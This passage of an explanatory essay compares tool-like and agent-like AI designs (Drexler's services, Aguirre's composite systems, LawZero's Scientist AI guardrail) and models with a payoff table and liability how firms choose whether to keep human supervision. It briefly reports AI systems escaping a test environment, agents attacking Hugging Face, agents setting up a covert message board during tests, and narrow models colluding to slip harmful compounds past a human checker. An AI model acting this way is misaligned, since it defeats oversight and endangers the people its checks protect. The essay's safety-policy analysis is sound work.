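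*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI systems nevertheless tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a stronger example. The developers had given the models tools in both cases, so neither shows that a model without tools would find a way to act.

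Gwern gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, because an agent can always choose not to act and so can do whatever a tool does. But he concedes that this assumes the agent has learned when to do nothing. Several of the agents in this year's incidents had not learned this. An agent that performs at least as well as a tool on average could also still cause much worse accidents.

### Broad ability from separate services

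Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* challenges the assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a large collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating documents or designing aircraft parts. One service would develop new services, so the collection could learn to do anything people wanted, although no single system could.

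Translation is his main example of a service that could be superhuman and safe. An excellent translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering. But each job begins with one text and ends with another, and training would reward the system only for translating well and efficiently, so a plan that extended beyond the document would earn no reward. A separate system would do the development work, and people could test each version thoroughly before releasing it.

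The same arrangement could speed up AI research, because services could automate research tasks one by one without any system rewriting itself. Drexler thinks basic AI research could safely move fast with little human guidance, as long as people closely manage the applications. But Narayanan thinks the main danger is a research loop with no people in it.

Companies already sell translation, speech recognition and many other AI services, and AI helps to develop new ones. But today's services are less separate than the ones Drexler describes, because a translation product and a coding product may both be restricted applications of the same general model. It is still conjecture that services could match a general agent at everything, and that few people would then want the agent.

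The main objection is that a customer could combine narrow services into a general autonomous agent. For example, a planning service could repeatedly call other services that send email, search the web and make payments until it reached a goal. Drexler accepts that the services he describes could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging. He also expects people to want some agents. A coding agent that finishes one job and stops would fit his model, so the popularity of coding agents doesn't refute him.

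### Composite systems

Aguirre's composite systems apply a similar idea within a single product. Developers would combine several AI components into a general, highly capable system that people would strictly control. In drug design, for example, a general language model without tools could turn a doctor's request into a list of requirements. A specialised chemistry model could propose compounds, and ordinary software could reject any that broke fixed safety rules. A chemist would decide what passed from each stage to the next.

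Pan and colleagues found that simple versions already exist in chemistry. It is a conjecture that people could keep real control as the components became much more capable than the chemist, and the evidence on automation bias makes this doubtful without a lot of care.

Bengio's group also objected that narrow systems could collude. The chemistry model and a model that checks its work could, in theory, cooperate to get a harmful compound past the chemist. The nearest real case is the message board that OpenAI's agents set up during the ExploitGym tests, though those agents were general. Drexler considers collusion fragile and easy to disrupt. Developers could use differently trained models and limit their communication to data in a fixed format, although OpenAI's experience shows that isolation can be harder to achieve than it looks.

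### How Scientist AI would work

In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would be highly intelligent but have no goals. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed version, in which an "Explainer" suggests relevant statements and a "Predictor" estimates probabilities.

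The training data needs special preparation. Language models learn to continue human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation along the way. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence about the person who wrote it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* contrasts "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". The system can be confident of the second statement and still doubt the first. (LawZero is the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded in 2025 to build this system.)

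To answer a question, the system averages over theories in proportion to how well the evidence supports them:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data).

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% probability that the patch is compatible with the company's database and a 10% probability that they conflict. If the chance of an outage is 1% in the first case and 60% in the second, the overall chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory, that the two are compatible, would underestimate the risk at 1%.

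The Predictor can then act as a guardrail, a check that an agent's proposed actions must pass before the agent can take them. In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the action goes ahead with the odds if it doesn't. If the chance of an outage is 6.9% with the patch and 2% without it, the odds are 0.069/0.931 = 0.074 with the patch and 0.02/0.98 = 0.020 without it, about 3.6 times as high. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.29, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the patch. Because the guardrail compares the two cases, it doesn't block an action for harm that would have happened anyway.

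The Scientist AI design also addresses Yudkowsky's example of the patient who gives up hope. Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers never reward the system for what happens after someone uses its predictions, so the system would have no incentive to make a gloomy prediction come true. The 2025 paper adds that users could ask about an imagined world in which the system has no influence, for example to prevent an election forecast from affecting the election.

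### What LawZero has shown so far

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to consistently underestimate danger across many separate questions. Few possible Predictors would do this, and the training would not favour them.

As a simplified example, suppose a catastrophe requires 20 answers to be wrong, each with a 10% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 occur is one in 10²⁰. If they all come from the same gap in the training data, it could be as high as 10%. The proof covers hidden goals within the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse or errors caused by missing data. It also assumes developers can prepare the data correctly, but the paper lists the requirements for this step without providing a method.

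The evidence on Scientist AI so far is almost entirely theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the proof as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. In late November, LawZero's research page listed one experiment, on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. The experiment could help researchers find out whether models can tell when they are in training, but it doesn't test Scientist AI. The page listed no trained Scientist AI, though LawZero may have unpublished work.

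LawZero now has much more money to build one. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million in September 2026, partly for computing power. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models.

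Even if the theory is right, a cautious guardrail will sometimes block harmless actions, though LawZero sees no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If the guardrail wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt about 63% of 100-step jobs at least once. A company in a hurry would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking an action.

The most serious objection is that somebody could put the Predictor in a loop. A program could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, feed the result back and repeat. The whole system would then be an agent, even though the Predictor would still have no goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent this, and LawZero is researching agents built on the Predictor. It plans to put the agency in separate code that people can inspect and to have the guardrail check each action, but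 someone who copied the Predictor could leave the guardrail out.

### Two firms and an outsider

All three designs can be turned into agents, so whether people use them as tools depends largely on incentives. Suppose two firms sell the same service and each decides whether to keep human supervision. A firm that drops supervision works faster and wins customers from a rival that keeps it. The table gives hypothetical annual profits in millions of dollars, with Firm A's first.

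| | Firm B keeps supervision | Firm B goes autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps supervision** | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
| **Firm A goes autonomous** | 14, 5 | 9, 9 |

Each firm that goes autonomous also causes an average of $6 million a year in harm to outsiders, which it doesn't have to pay for.

Firm A earns $4 million more by going autonomous, whatever Firm B does. It earns $14 million instead of $10 million if B keeps supervision, and $9 million instead of $5 million if B doesn't. Firm B is in the same position, so both go autonomous. Both then earn less than before, and outsiders lose $12 million a year. Customers may get faster service, which the table doesn't include. A promise to keep supervision wouldn't help, because each firm would still gain $4 million by breaking it.

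Strong enough liability changes the result. If each firm pays for all the harm it causes, going autonomous brings in an extra $4 million but costs $6 million in damages, so both keep supervision. If victims recover only half of their losses, because they can't prove what happened or never notice the harm, the expected cost falls to $3 million and both firms go autonomous again. In this example, firms have to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm before liability makes them keep supervision.

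Liability also lets a firm deploy an autonomous system once it is safe enough. If better engineering cut the expected harm from $6 million to $1 million, a firm could pay for all of it and still gain from autonomy. A robotaxi company with a good safety record might be in this position.

Liability works badly for catastrophes. Suppose the $6 million is the expected annual harm from a one-in-1,000 chance of a $6 billion disaster. A firm with $1 billion in assets can't pay more than $1 billion, so its expected cost is only $1 million a year and it chooses the autonomous system. Governments could require insurance for the full amount, but insurers may not offer it when nobody can estimate the risk.

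An enforceable limit avoids that problem by penalising the choice before any harm occurs. The expected penalty has to exceed the $4 million gain, so if inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the fine must be more than $16 million. Both firms would then earn $10 million instead of $9 million, so each would have a reason to support the rule as long as it also binds its rival. If autonomy instead raised each firm's profits to, say, $11 million, neither would have that reason, and the demand for a limit would have to come from the people at risk.

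The limit works less well if Firm B is in a country that doesn't enforce it. Firm A then keeps supervision and earns $5 million, Firm B earns $14 million, and outsiders still lose $6 million. The rule halves the harm, but at Firm A's expense.

### Aguirre's limits and the objections to them

Aguirre proposes both kinds of rule. He would cap the computation for training a model at 10²⁷ operations and for running one at 10²⁰ operations per second. He would also impose strict liability on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Developers of narrower, weaker or more passive systems would face lighter rules. Bengio also wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, so he evidently doesn't expect a safer design to be enough.

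Some critics consider such limits unenforceable, though caps on computation are easier to enforce than most rules about software, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the largest data centres are hard to hide. A fixed cap would become less effective as training methods improved. If developers each year needed only a third as much computation as the year before for the same result, a model trained at the cap three years from now would match one trained today with 27 times as much computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would mean monitoring smaller data centres that are harder to track.

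The cap also limits capability rather than autonomy. A company could take a model well below the cap, connect it to tools and remove the person who approves its actions. These changes require very little computation. Only the liability rule addresses that choice directly, and it applies most strongly to systems that are also general and capable. In 2012, Karnofsky responded to the argument that people would race to build agents. He called for security measures to stop anyone from launching unsafe ones, but didn't explain what those measures would be. Aguirre's proposals are one attempt to supply them.

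Another objection is that limits would sacrifice large benefits. Suppose only a system above the cap could discover a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. A five-year delay would mean 500,000 more deaths. But if the delay also cut 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, it would save a million lives on average. At 0.05 percentage points the two would balance. Nobody knows the probability that precisely, and the calculation holds only if narrower tools couldn't find the treatment, which Aguirre would dispute. People who expect little from systems above the cap, or who think disaster fairly likely, will find the limits easy to accept.

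Critics also argue that limits would weaken defenders, since criminals and hostile governments would ignore the limits. Aguirre's rules would still allow some useful defences, such as a narrow system that disconnects an infected computer within seconds, without approval, and can do nothing else. The objection is stronger when defenders need to find unknown flaws in their software before attackers do, because that work rewards general ability. A defender who has to use a model below the cap could lose to an attacker who doesn't.
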